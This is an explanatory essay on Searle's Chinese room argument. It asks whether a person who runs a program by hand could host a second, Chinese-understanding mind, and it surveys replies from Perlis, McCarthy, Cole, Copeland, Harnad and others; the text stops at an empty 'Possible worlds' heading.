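# Could a person running a program by hand host a second mind without knowing it?

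## The person who runs the program, and the question about him

The Chinese room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) about whether running a computer program is enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself produce understanding. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it ever since.

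Some critics agree with Searle that the man understands no Chinese. They reply that running the program might create a second mind in his head, one that does understand Chinese and whose thoughts he cannot notice. Could that happen, and if not, what rules it out?

### Rules about shapes

A computer program is formal, meaning that its rules identify symbols only by their shape. Suppose a clerk has a strip of paper with three strokes, then a cross, then two more strokes, and a card with the instruction "rub out the cross and close the gap". He does so and is left with five strokes in a row. Anyone who reads a row of strokes as a number can see that the clerk has added three and two. The clerk can follow the card without ever having heard of addition, because he only has to tell a cross from a stroke.

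"He rubbed out a cross" and "he added two numbers" both correctly describe what the clerk did, at different levels. An electronic computer can be described at more levels than a strip of paper. An engineer can describe it as switches opening and closing, a programmer as the steps of a program, and a user, if the program is the right sort, as one side of a conversation.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote programs for people to run by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote in "Intelligent Machinery" (1948) of a "paper machine" that played chess. A paper machine is a list of simple steps in ordinary language for a person, the operator, to carry out. The operator need not know chess, or even that a game is going on. He can produce the right reply to a string such as "N–QB7" without knowing what either string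 means. Turing, who did know chess, used such a program to play against the computer scientist Alick Glennie in the summer of 1952, because it was too complex for the early computers to run.

Even in the chess case, it is hard to say who is playing. If someone who has never heard of chess sits in a closed room, follows Turing's instructions and slips good moves under the door, he may now know how to play without realising it, or the chess player may be the whole arrangement of man, manual and paper. The question is harder still if he memorises the manual and does all the work in his head.

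In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, under the pen name A. Dneprov, published "The Game", a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary digits to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Unsurprisingly, none of them noticed, because each did only a tiny piece of the work, whereas the man in Searle's thought experiment does all of it himself.

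### Computationalism

By the late 1970s some researchers in artificial intelligence held that a computer with the right program literally understands what it processes. Searle called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, his name for the view that the computer is only a useful tool for studying the mind.

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's article, later complained that hardly anyone would accept the label "strong AI". In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) therefore restated Searle's target as computationalism, a position that many people did hold. Computationalism is the thesis that anything that runs the right program thereby produces the corresponding mental states. On this view, if some program is the right one for understanding Chinese, then running it anywhere produces an understanding of Chinese.

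A physical process runs, or implements, a program when its states and transitions match those that the program specifies. A program on a disk or a printed page does nothing, so a computationalist need not think that the page has a mind. For the clerk's card, the process has to start with two groups of strokes and a cross and end with one group of strokes, whether the strokes are ink, chalk or pebbles. The same holds for a program of any size.

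Harnad thinks computationalism depends on this independence from hardware. If all implementations of a program are mentally equivalent and one of them lacks a mental state, then none of them has that state merely by running the program. A person with a book of rules seems to be one possible implementation.

### Searle's room

Searle was considering a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a human reader who is asked will answer that he did not. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the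 story and that the program explained how human beings understand stories. Searle rejected both claims, but the question of a second mind concerns the first. He added that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and was meant to cover any program.

Searle imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which shapes in that batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the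 program.

After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers have written them so well, that nobody outside can tell his written answers from those of a native Chinese speaker, so he would pass the Turing test in Chinese. For comparison, Searle has the people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he knows what the English answers are about, while in Chinese he knows only which shape to put after which.

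Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and that the word has several senses. He agreed, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said his argument needs only clear cases, and that he understands nothing at all in Chinese. He argued that the computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he carries out the same program. Searle still thought that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks. He attributed its thinking to its biological causal powers, not to running a program.

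### The systems reply, and the man who memorises everything

Searle presented the example to people who worked in artificial intelligence, collected their objections and noted where each came from. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger with the rules, the scratch paper and pencils, and the stores of Chinese symbols. He does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese on its own. On this view, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does.

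Searle answered by getting rid of everything outside the man. In this internalised version of the thought experiment, the man memorises the rules and all the stored symbols and does every calculation in his head. He no longer needs the ledger, the paper or the room, and he can work outdoors. No actual person could do this with a program good enough for open conversation. Harnad sets aside the objection that a human being would be too slow or inept for the task because, he says, this is not a difficulty in principle.

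Searle argued that the man now incorporates the entire system and still understands no Chinese. Since "there isn't anything at all to the system that he does not encompass," Searle concluded that the system cannot understand Chinese either.

In the original version of the Chinese room, a defender of the systems reply could say that the man and a roomful of paper together made up a larger system that understood Chinese. In the internalised version there is no paper, and the whole program runs inside the man. A computationalist who accepts this set-up must still say that there is understanding of Chinese, because the right program is running. If the man does not understand Chinese, then whatever does must also be inside him.

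Some of Searle's critics accepted this. *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) is a debate that four cognitive scientists conducted electronically. One of them, the computer scientist Donald Perlis, compared the internalised version with the levels in an ordinary computer. He argued that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, and that Searle's mind, by working through the program, produces another mind one level up, so that Searle does for that mind roughly what neurons do for his own.

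A second subject is a mind that is distinct from the operator's and exists only because he runs the program. One can also call it a passenger, since it would be in a head that somebody else already occupies. Perlis's position is a form of the virtual mind reply, according to which the running program creates a new understander that is neither the operator nor the whole system.

### The argument in steps

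Harnad took Searle's side in the 1992 debate and set the argument out in four numbered steps, the third of which contains two separate denials. With the denials apart, the argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that computationalism is true, so that understanding Chinese arises from every implementation of the right program.
2. Suppose that the operator himself runs the right program.
3. The operator does not understand Chinese.
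4. Nobody and nothing else in him understands Chinese.
5. Therefore computationalism should be rejected.

Steps 1 and 2 imply that someone or something understands Chinese as a result of the operator's work. In the internalised version, that could only be the operator or something else in him. Step 3 excludes the operator and step 4 excludes everything else, so the two suppositions cannot both be true. Searle and Harnad reject only the first.

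The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter form of the argument, without step 4, roughly as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. The first premise already specifies that the system running the program should come to understand, and the second assumes that I am that system. Harnad writes only that understanding "arises" from running the program, which leaves open whose understanding it is, so he also has to exclude the other candidates. Even Schank was inconsistent about what does the understanding. The title of a 1978 paper of his credits the computer, while the text credits the program.

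Step 2 looks like a mere stipulation, although Patrick Hayes, who also took part in the 1992 debate, doubted that a person who consciously follows rules is running the program at all. Step 3 rests on the operator's first-person testimony, which is a person's sincere report of what they do and do not understand or experience. If someone asks him in English whether he understands the Chinese, he will sincerely answer that he does not. Some critics dispute even step 3 and argue that the operator himself understands the Chinese unconsciously.

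Step 4 is the claim that there is no second subject. In the debate that Hayes and colleagues published, Harnad asked whether anyone or anything else in Searle would understand Chinese, and answered no. Perlis answered yes, and demanded to know what argument Searle had for saying no. Searle had given reasons in 1980 against the idea that a separate part of the man understands Chinese, and Harnad thought step 4 plausible enough to stand without a proof.

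## What a second subject would be

Many critics of Searle hold that something understands Chinese when the operator runs the program, but they disagree about who or what does. Only the last claim in this table is about a second subject.

| Claim | Who or what understands Chinese | What the operator says if someone asks him in English whether he understands it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious understanding | The operator, and he knows it | "Yes", and he can translate |
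| Unconscious understanding | The operator, but he is not aware of it | "No", although he might become aware of it later |
| Systems reply | The whole of operator, rules and records | "No" |
| Second subject | A mind distinct from the operator's, which exists because he runs the program | "No", and he cannot find the other mind's thoughts in his own |

Asking in Chinese doesn't help. The program is good enough to pass for a native speaker, so it would produce a "yes" on all four claims even if Searle were right and nothing understood Chinese.

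If the operator came to understand Chinese consciously, he would notice, and he could say in English that the story was about a man with a burned hamburger. Some defenders of the systems reply have suggested that memorising and working with the symbols might give him this understanding. In the debate that Hayes and colleagues published, Harnad granted that this is logically possible, though he did not believe it.

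Badly chosen rules could also let the operator understand in an uninteresting way. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that if the rules gave dictionary entries for the characters, the operator could use his own knowledge of the world to think of an answer in English and then translate it. McCarthy therefore excluded translation into English, facts stored in English, and any attempt by the operator to break the code. Any knowledge of restaurants in the answers must then come from the program and its data.

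Unconscious understanding is harder to tell apart from a second subject, because in both cases the operator sincerely says that he understands nothing. The difference is that unconscious understanding would be the operator's own. Harnad argued that only a being capable of conscious understanding can understand something unconsciously, and that such understanding must be potentially conscious. If he is right, an operator who understood Chinese unconsciously could in principle become aware of it, as people do when they recall a forgotten name. He would have no more access to a second subject's thoughts than to any other person's.

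A letter writer complained in The New York Review of Books that Searle had misread the systems reply as the claim that the whole system gives one of its parts new powers. The writer had earlier argued that he understands English and his brain does not. Searle had answered that one might as well say that a person digests pizza and his stomach does not. The writer thought this answer depended on the verb "digest" and invited readers to try "eat" or "enjoy" instead, since a stomach digests pizza but doesn't enjoy it.

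Once the operator has memorised everything, a defender of the systems reply has to explain how the system can understand Chinese when the operator does not. The virtual mind reply avoids this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the only issue is whether running the program creates understanding, no matter who does the understanding.

Not everyone uses these labels in the same way. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, favoured "the system reply" and then described two personalities in one man, Man1, who carries out the rules and knows no Chinese, and Man2, who knows Chinese. By the definitions used here, Man2 is a second subject.

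The operator could still believe there was a second subject in his head if a computationalist convinced him, just as people believe in other minds they cannot observe directly.

### Several minds in one body

The idea of a second subject is as old as Searle's article. McCarthy (1980) called the operator Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft from April of that year. McCarthy thought that Jekyll, unlike Hyde, understands Chinese if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding, which he did not list.

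McCarthy noted that Stevenson's two characters take turns with a single body, whereas Searle's operator interprets a program that specifies the other character. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. It can run a chess program without containing any facts about chess. In a later letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1990) compared the operator to a computer running an interpreter and said that Searle had confused the capabilities of programs at different levels.

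McCarthy also thought that people find a second mind so odd because human beings do not ordinarily carry out several independent mental processes. If they did, he wrote, we might have to say that Searle3 wrote the article, while Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it and almost stopped him from posting it.

Two of the commentaries published with Searle's article in 1980 also suggested a second mind. Marvin Minsky used a spoof magazine article from the year 2080 to attack what he called the "single-agent fallacy", the belief that each mind contains a single believer who does all the believing. He thought that ordinary minds consist of parts that interpret, and often misinterpret, one another's activity. He supposed that if one part of a mind merely did the housekeeping for another, each would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales. An operator who needed a year to work out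 one reply might be running a mind for which only a moment passed.

Still, Minsky thought the example was too simple, because the man's Chinese has no connection to anything else he knows. In Minsky's view, the finer points of understanding come from agreements and conflicts among the parts of a mind.

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, set out the conditions in more detail. They agreed with Searle that his example, as he described it, involves no understanding. They noted that the operator handles the symbols correctly but would not hurry home if told in Chinese that his house was on fire. In their view, handling symbols amounts to understanding only if it can interact with beliefs, motives, perceptions and decisions in a larger system. No program at the time was part of such a system.

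But they also thought the larger system could itself consist of programs. If Searle faithfully carried out all of them, mental processes would occur without his knowing their nature. Sloman and Croucher called the mind that might result a "passenger", and thought it could even learn about its host. If some of the rules told the operator to use what he saw and heard, the passenger could draw conclusions about him from his behaviour and from what other people said about him, without his ever finding out.

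These conditions help with a question Harnad raised in the 1992 debate. If he does some mathematics by rote without understanding it, does a virtual mind in him understand it? On Sloman and Croucher's view it does not, because a recipe for long division has no beliefs or motives to interact with. So a computationalist need not think that everyone who follows a recipe hosts a second mind, since the program would have to be the right kind for a mind.

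One can accept the possibility of a second mind as an objection to Searle and still reject computationalism, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin did. His paper "Computation and Consciousness" (1989) describes Olympia, an imaginary computer made of water buckets, and argues against the view that running a program could make such a machine conscious. But Maudlin also thought that Searle's argument failed. He wrote that Searle had done nothing to discount "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning two separate minds at the same time.

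The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole denied that the operator becomes the system by memorising it. They compared the result to multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese in the same head. The English speaker's ignorance would then be no evidence about the Chinese speaker. David Chalmers (1996) similarly described two mental systems in the same physical space. He thought they could be distinct because the organisation that produces one system's experiences is quite different from that which produces the other's.

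### A mind one level up

Block also took part in the 1992 debate with Perlis, Harnad and Hayes, published in *Minds and Machines*. They used the term "virtual systems" for the higher levels at which a running program can be described, such as the level of conversation. They asked whether a virtual system that can be interpreted as having a mind really has one.

Perlis said that a second mind exists if computationalism is true, and Harnad said that it exists only in the interpretation. Hayes rejected Searle's argument because he doubted that the operator runs the program at all. Block did not share that doubt.

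Perlis took the idea of several minds from Maudlin and added an account of how they would be related. Programmers write in a source language. The computer carries out each line as a series of simpler instructions in machine language, and each of those as a series of still simpler steps, called microcode. Perlis thought the operator's brain, his mind and the second mind would form levels of the same kind. The operator's work would produce the second mind, so the two minds would not run side by side. If he fell into a coma, he could no longer follow the rules, and the second mind would collapse.

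Perlis called the second mind Virtual Jah-Sur and considered what would happen if the operator had to speak the Chinese answers aloud. The operator would painstakingly move his mouth according to the rules, knowing only that he was making odd noises. Jah-Sur would recognize the noises as Mandarin words but know nothing of the effort that went into each sound. The two need not even share the brain area that controls speech, because Perlis thought the operator's thinking could produce a virtual speech area for Jah-Sur. He was describing what computationalism supposes and did not claim to have proved it.

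Searle objected in 1980 that a "Chinese subsystem" in the man would be only a part of his English subsystem, the part that shuffles meaningless symbols according to English rules. On Perlis's account, this describes the shuffling fairly, but the shuffling produces the second mind, so Perlis would not look for that mind among the operator's own thoughts.

Perlis also thought we should expect the operator to notice nothing, because higher levels are by definition not "seen" at lower ones and Searle chose to put himself at the lower level. This slightly overstates the case. A good chess player who carried out Turing's chess program could recognise what it was for, so someone at the lower level can sometimes work out what is happening at the higher one. But an operator who worked out that there was a second mind would still not have its thoughts, and the hypothesis requires only that he lacks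 those.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (2002) found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the operator's steps without affecting his consciousness. He illustrated this by imagining the work spread over the population of India. In 1984, Cole had constructed an example with the opposite effect, in which each of his own neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing. The neurons would think it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. Even if they all thought only in Chinese, it would not follow that Cole thought only in Chinese.

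The operator is like one of these neurons, except that he does all the work himself. His disbelief in a second mind is therefore weak evidence against one. But Cole knew from the start that his neurons produced a mind, and nobody knows whether the operator's work produces a second one.

### "What did you have for breakfast?"

Perlis describes how a second mind would depend on the operator's. Cole argued separately in 1991 that the second mind could not simply be the operator's.

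Schank's programs answered questions about what other people did in restaurants. If an English speaker and a Chinese speaker hear the same story about a man in a restaurant, they should agree on whether he ate the hamburger, so their answers don't show whether they are one person or two. To pass an unrestricted Turing test, a program must also handle personal questions. Cole's examples include "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"

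Suppose someone asks the operator in English how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. He answers that he is six foot two and had toast. Then someone hands him the same questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, not knowing that he has just answered these questions, and hands back characters that mean "I am five foot four and had rice porridge."

The operator answers in English from his own memory, but the Chinese answers come from the program and its data. His opinions don't affect them, and anyone else who followed the same rules without a mistake would have produced the same characters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the operator's only trait that matters is his industriousness.

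The argument relies on the logical principle that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of the bearer of one name is true of the bearer of the other. Let O be the operator, and let C be whoever understands the Chinese questions and sincerely answers them, if anyone does.

1. If C is O, then C and O have all the same beliefs.
2. C believes that he had porridge for breakfast and no toast. O believes that he had toast and no porridge.
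3. Therefore C is not O.

The Chinese answers add up to a coherent life history, and so do the English ones, but the two histories have almost nothing in common. People sometimes contradict themselves, so it would be reasonable to attribute both beliefs to a single person if the answers disagreed only about breakfast. That explanation is much less reasonable when the answers describe two such different lives.

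So far C could still be the system as a whole. To rule this out, Cole imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories, beliefs and desires, and whoever answers in one language denies knowing the other. If there are understanders here, there seem to be two. They cannot both be identical with the one system that runs the program, because then they would be identical with each other. Nothing favours the Chinese speaker over the Korean speaker as the one identical with the system, so Cole concluded that neither is. He also concluded that minds in general are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

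A defender of the systems reply could answer that the system understands both languages and that its denials are false, like those of a spy who claims to know no Russian. But a spy has a single set of aims, which explains the lie. In Cole's program, nothing connects the two sets of memories and desires, so it is hard to say who would be lying.

### The novelist and her characters

A novelist may invent a man who is taller than she is and admires politicians she detests. Because their traits differ, he is not the novelist, but nobody concludes that there is a second person in her head. The differences show only that if such a man existed, he would be someone other than her.

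Cole's conclusion about the operator is also conditional. If running the program creates understanding of Chinese, the mind that understands is not the operator's. This is enough for Cole to argue that the operator's failure to understand leaves open whether running the program creates understanding, but it does not show that a second mind exists.

Still, some differences between the two cases favour Cole. The novelist understands every line she gives her character and writes it from her own knowledge and imagination, so any thought that went into the character was hers. The operator contributes no such understanding, knowledge or imagination to the Chinese answers.

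Schank's commentary on Searle's article instead attributes understanding to the person who wrote the rules, and denies it to both Searle and the computer's hardware. The Chinese speaker would then be a fictional character whom the programmers had written in advance. But a program for open conversation has to answer questions that its programmers never thought of, perhaps long after they are dead, so they did not choose each answer as a novelist chooses each sentence.

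The record of the porridge in the program's data also helps produce the answer about breakfast. In a novel, a character's breakfast causes nothing, and only the novelist's idea of it affects what she writes. So the Chinese speaker depends less on an author's mind than a character in a novel does. The principle of identity can't settle whether this makes the Chinese speaker a subject, because that would take a theory of what a mind is.

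The encyclopedia mentions characters in computer games, and generative systems such as ChatGPT, as familiar models of virtual agents. A game might have one clever character who understands Chinese and one stupid character who speaks only English. These traits are incompatible, so they cannot both belong to the console that runs the game. This is Cole's argument again, and it has the same limit, because the characters would differ from the console even if neither had a mind.

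### Is anyone playing chess?

A simpler test is an operator who produces chess moves without knowing it. Perlis described a version in which the instructions deal with patterns of dots and commands to small motors. They never mention moves or pieces, and the operator has no idea that a game is going on. With good enough rules, the play might be brilliant. Perlis said that nobody would deny this is chess, but that the operator is not playing it "in any interesting sense".

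Harnad denied that a chess program really plays chess. He argued that chess needs someone to play it, and that in a chess program "there is nobody home". He saw only symbols that people can systematically interpret as chess, which he called virtual chess.

He added that levels have nothing to do with the operator's ignorance. If the rules were about whole moves but used Morse code or Chinese characters for the pieces and squares, the operator still would not know that he was playing chess. This is a good point against Perlis's explanation, but the second subject does not depend on that explanation. If the operator broke the code, he could follow the game and see why a move was good, but the moves would still come from the rules, and he might have preferred others. If he learned to read Chinese, he would understand the answers he hands back, including the one about porridge, even though he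 himself had toast.

Perlis's claim that this is chess does not establish that there is a player besides the operator. Perhaps chess can go on without a player, in which case a conversation, and some kind of understanding, might go on without a second subject. Harnad mentioned a proposal of this sort in the debate, in which understanding would occur in Searle as an unconscious process but not in anyone's mind. If chess does need a player, as Harnad thought, we have to know that there is one before we can call the activity chess. The example does show that a person can work for hours without knowing the most useful description of what he is producing.

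Searle doubted that any one description is the right one. In *Scientific American* he imagined a bored operator who decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window takes them for stock-market predictions. He argued that symbols defined only by their shape allow any number of interpretations. McCarthy replied that if each letter of an English text is replaced with another, the result generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. For Chinese he expected the limit to be no more than a few hundred characters. A reader who decides that the character for "dog" means IBM has to keep that meaning in every later sentence, and all the other characters must still make sense. McCarthy thought the stock-market reading would fail this test very soon.

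Harnad agreed that a program able to pass the Turing test could be consistently interpreted as having a mind, unlike a stone or a thermostat. But he insisted that being interpretable as having a mind differs from having one, just as a simulated fire differs from a real one. In a draft passage for his letter, McCarthy treated it as optional whether to say that a system "really has" the beliefs and goals that best explain its behaviour. He added that people have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another.

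## From "I do not understand" to "nothing in me understands"

When the operator says that he understands no Chinese, he is talking about himself. Step 4 of the argument is about everything in him. In his answer to the systems reply, Searle moved from the man to the system in a single sentence. The man understands nothing of the Chinese, he wrote, "and a fortiori neither does the system", because there is nothing in the system that isn't in the man. (*A fortiori* means "with all the more reason".)

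As it stands, the inference is invalid. A man who has swallowed a watch has something in him that keeps perfect time, but he may have no idea what time it is. To get from step 3 to step 4, Searle needs a further premise:

*If something in a person understands a thing, then the person understands it too.*

The inference is valid with this part-to-whole premise. If a Chinese speaker in the operator's head would make the operator himself understand Chinese, and he doesn't understand it, then there is no Chinese speaker in his head.

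Some things carry over from a part of a person to the whole. If a man's hand touches the wall, he touches the wall. Searle once compared understanding to digestion, and a man digests whatever his stomach digests. But a man who swallows a watch doesn't gain its ability to keep time. Since no general rule settles what carries over from part to whole, the premise can be true only because of something special about understanding.

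The premise is plausible for a person's own faculties. If part of a woman's brain recognises a face, we naturally say that she recognises it, perhaps without being aware that she does. But a second subject would not be one of the operator's faculties. The premise would imply that a second subject could never understand anything its host doesn't, and nobody who believes in a second subject will grant that.

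A computationalist could use the premise to argue against step 3. If the right program produces an understanding of Chinese in the operator, then by the premise he understands Chinese, whatever he says. Searle had come across a similar view in one version of the systems reply, according to which the man "as a formal symbol manipulation system" understands Chinese, though not as a native speaker does, since he doesn't know that the story is about hamburgers.

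### Taxable assets and cricket balls

The philosopher Jack Copeland criticised Searle's inference in both the original room and the internalised version. In the original room, the operator, whom Copeland calls Clerk, is only one part of it. Copeland argued in 2002 that Clerk's not understanding Chinese doesn't entail that the room doesn't, just as Clerk's having no taxable assets in Japan doesn't entail that an organisation Clerk belongs to has none there.

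Robert Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, called this comparison fallacious because company law creates such organisations to act as proxies for individuals, and the room is nothing like that. But a form of inference is invalid if even one instance has a true premise and a false conclusion, and that instance need not resemble the room. Copeland called his objection the "logical reply" and did not claim that the room understands anything. Damper thought it added little to the systems reply, because that reply can also be taken to mean only that the understanding *could* be in the system.

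In the internalised version the man is the whole, so the inference goes from the whole to its parts. Copeland took Searle to be relying on the principle that if you can't do something, no part of you can. In a 1993 book he imagined fanatical AI researchers who take over part of a man's brain without his knowledge and use it to solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2002 that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball could not solve one on paper. Copeland suggested that, in the same way, a homunculus (a little man) in Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not.

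Damper found Copeland's story of the stolen brain tissue wildly imaginative and totally implausible, and sympathised with Harnad, who dismissed such cases as "heroics". But a man who memorises a complete program for Chinese conversation is hardly more realistic, so a defender of Searle can't very well reject Copeland's story for being far-fetched.

The cricket example is weak for a different reason: nobody thinks the fielder's brain contains a mathematician. Saying that the brain "solves" an equation may mean only that some process in it reaches a result that fits the equation. The fielder doesn't notice this process, but it isn't a second subject. The example does refute the principle that no part of a person can do what he can't, but Searle could give up that principle and keep the narrower premise about understanding.

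The fielder's calculations also clearly belong to him, because they guide his own hand. The man with the stolen brain tissue is closer to Searle's operator, since the results are useless to him and serve other people's purposes. Even so, in the story only the researchers understand the equations.

### Neurons that know Chinese

Cole's conscious neurons are a better counterexample to the part-to-whole premise than the fielder's calculations, because the neurons are subjects. If they think only in Chinese and he knows only English, then billions of things in him understand Chinese although he does not. If this situation is possible, the premise is not a truth of logic. The example is no evidence that anyone's head contains such minds, though, because Cole stipulated that the neurons are conscious.

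Searle himself described a similar case. Some critics had suggested that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle imagined himself in the computer's place, inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He called himself the robot's homunculus and said that the robot has no mental states. So Searle, inside the robot, understands English, but the robot doesn't.

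A robot isn't a person, so Searle did not contradict the part-to-whole premise. But he would have to explain why an English speaker inside a robot doesn't give the robot understanding, while a Chinese speaker inside a man would have to make the man understand Chinese.

Cole used his neurons mainly to argue in the opposite direction, that they would be wrong to deny that together they produce an English speaker. Searle could agree, because he thought that neurons produce a mind through their biological causal powers, whatever the neurons believed. He discussed a program that simulates every synapse, or connection between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man runs it by turning valves on water pipes, and in a later version by doing all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Searle thought that this would produce no understanding, because it copies only the pattern of the firings and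 not their power to cause mental states. If he is right, there is no second subject in the man, but that conclusion rests on a theory about what produces minds and not on the man's ignorance of Chinese.

### The Chinese subsystem and the stomach

Searle gave other reasons for step 4. He considered the suggestion that the man has two largely separate subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and answered that they are not even remotely alike. He said the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers and that it is answering questions about them, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggles come after which.

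Someone who believes there is a second mind can reply that this describes only what the operator knows. If the program produced a Chinese speaker, his beliefs would come from the program and its data, and if computationalism is true, some of them would be about hamburgers. Searle could object that nothing in the data connects the Chinese word for "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. That is a serious objection to computationalism, but it applies equally to an electronic computer with nobody inside, so if it succeeds, Searle doesn't need the operator to make his case.

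Searle also asked what independent grounds there are for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese. The only grounds he could find were that the man has a program and can pass the Turing test. But the two sides disagree about whether passing the test is enough for understanding. Searle therefore objected that the systems reply begs the question by assuming what it is supposed to prove.

This is fair against anyone who says that the operator's Chinese answers prove there is a second mind in him. But a critic of Searle can claim less. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument already imply that someone or something in the operator understands Chinese, so the critic needs no further evidence to say so. The philosopher John Haugeland argued along these lines in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to the theory, certain formal operations are enough to implement another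 mind. What Searle notices while he carries them out is irrelevant, because he is only the implementer.

Searle's remaining objection was that the systems reply would put minds everywhere. At some level of description, he wrote, the stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If a program with the right input and output is enough for a mind, then the stomach, the heart and the liver may all understand things. He argued that we can't exclude the stomach on the grounds that it takes in food while the Chinese subsystem takes in information, because the Chinese characters aren't information to the operator either. Only the programmers treat them as information, and they could treat the input and output of his digestion the same way.

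Searle connected this with McCarthy's 1979 remark that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He answered that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that the study of the mind starts from facts like this. In his view, a theory that doesn't distinguish minds from livers doesn't explain what is special about minds.

But a computationalist need not believe that stomachs think. The thesis is that the *right* program produces a mind, and a stomach that runs some program no more understands Chinese than a pocket calculator does. Searle would have to show that the stomach runs a program good enough for Chinese conversation. Its states and transitions would have to match those the program specifies, including what it would do if the questions were different, so it isn't enough that someone could call its contents questions and answers. How strict the match must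 be depends on what counts as running a program, which is a difficult question. If a stomach did pass a strict test, a computationalist would have to accept that it produced a Chinese speaker, but there is no reason to think that any stomach would pass.

### Who is begging the question?

Perlis thought it was Searle who begged the question. In the debate that Hayes and colleagues published, he described computationalism as the claim that a mind arises at a higher level from processes that are not themselves mental. Step 4 is the claim that no such mind arises in the operator, and Perlis thought Searle's only support for it was his opinion that there is no mind there but his own. He called the man in the room a distraction, because Searle's argument would have been just as bad if he had pointed to an ordinary computer and said that nothing in it understands Chinese.

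Harnad replied that a thought experiment relies on intuition and so can't be a proof. The claims that the operator doesn't understand and that nothing else in him does are both judgments about what is plausible. He said that he and Searle had both acknowledged that it was logically possible for memorising the program to create a second conscious mind. But nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and it is still reasonable to believe that it doesn't. On Harnad's account, Searle showed that a thesis that had seemed plausible has an implausible consequence, and counted this as evidence against it. Harnad thought that people who answer that the consequence isn't *impossible* are using science fiction to save their theory.

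Perlis answered that the implausible consequence is computationalism itself, so anyone who finds it implausible disbelieved computationalism from the start, and the room adds no argument against it. He was only pointing out that Searle hadn't disproved computationalism. He wasn't trying to prove it, and thought it might be "implausible and still true".

Hayes agreed with Perlis that Searle had missed something about levels, but admitted that he and his colleagues did not fully understand levels either. He felt like someone who has glimpsed a new kind of creature and hears from a blind man that it could not exist.

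Harnad answered the claim that the room adds nothing. Before Searle, he said, people could suppose whatever they liked about a computer that conversed in Chinese, because nobody could look inside another mind. Searle found what Harnad called a "periscope", since he could run the same program himself and honestly report that he understood nothing. Harnad's answer therefore depends heavily on what we can learn from the operator's report about minds other than his own.

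If the argument is supposed to be a proof, Perlis is right. Harnad doesn't defend it as a proof, and he later wrote that speculation about an understanding system inside Searle shows only that it isn't one. Damper suspected that defenders of the systems reply would heartily agree.

But Perlis was wrong to say that the implausible consequence is just computationalism. Computationalism implies that a computer with the right program would understand Chinese. To conclude that a man could have a second mind in his head, we must also assume that he can run the program. Someone might reasonably find two minds in one head harder to believe than one mind in a machine, and for that person the thought experiment is some evidence against computationalism.

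How much evidence it is depends on whether we can trust our sense of what is plausible in such a strange case. Damper doubted that we can, because the operator's feat of memory is so far beyond human abilities that nobody knows what it would be like to perform it. He compared this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. Damper also thought Searle had left readers too many details to fill in. They fill them in differently, so they disagree about which objection is decisive.

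### Possible worlds

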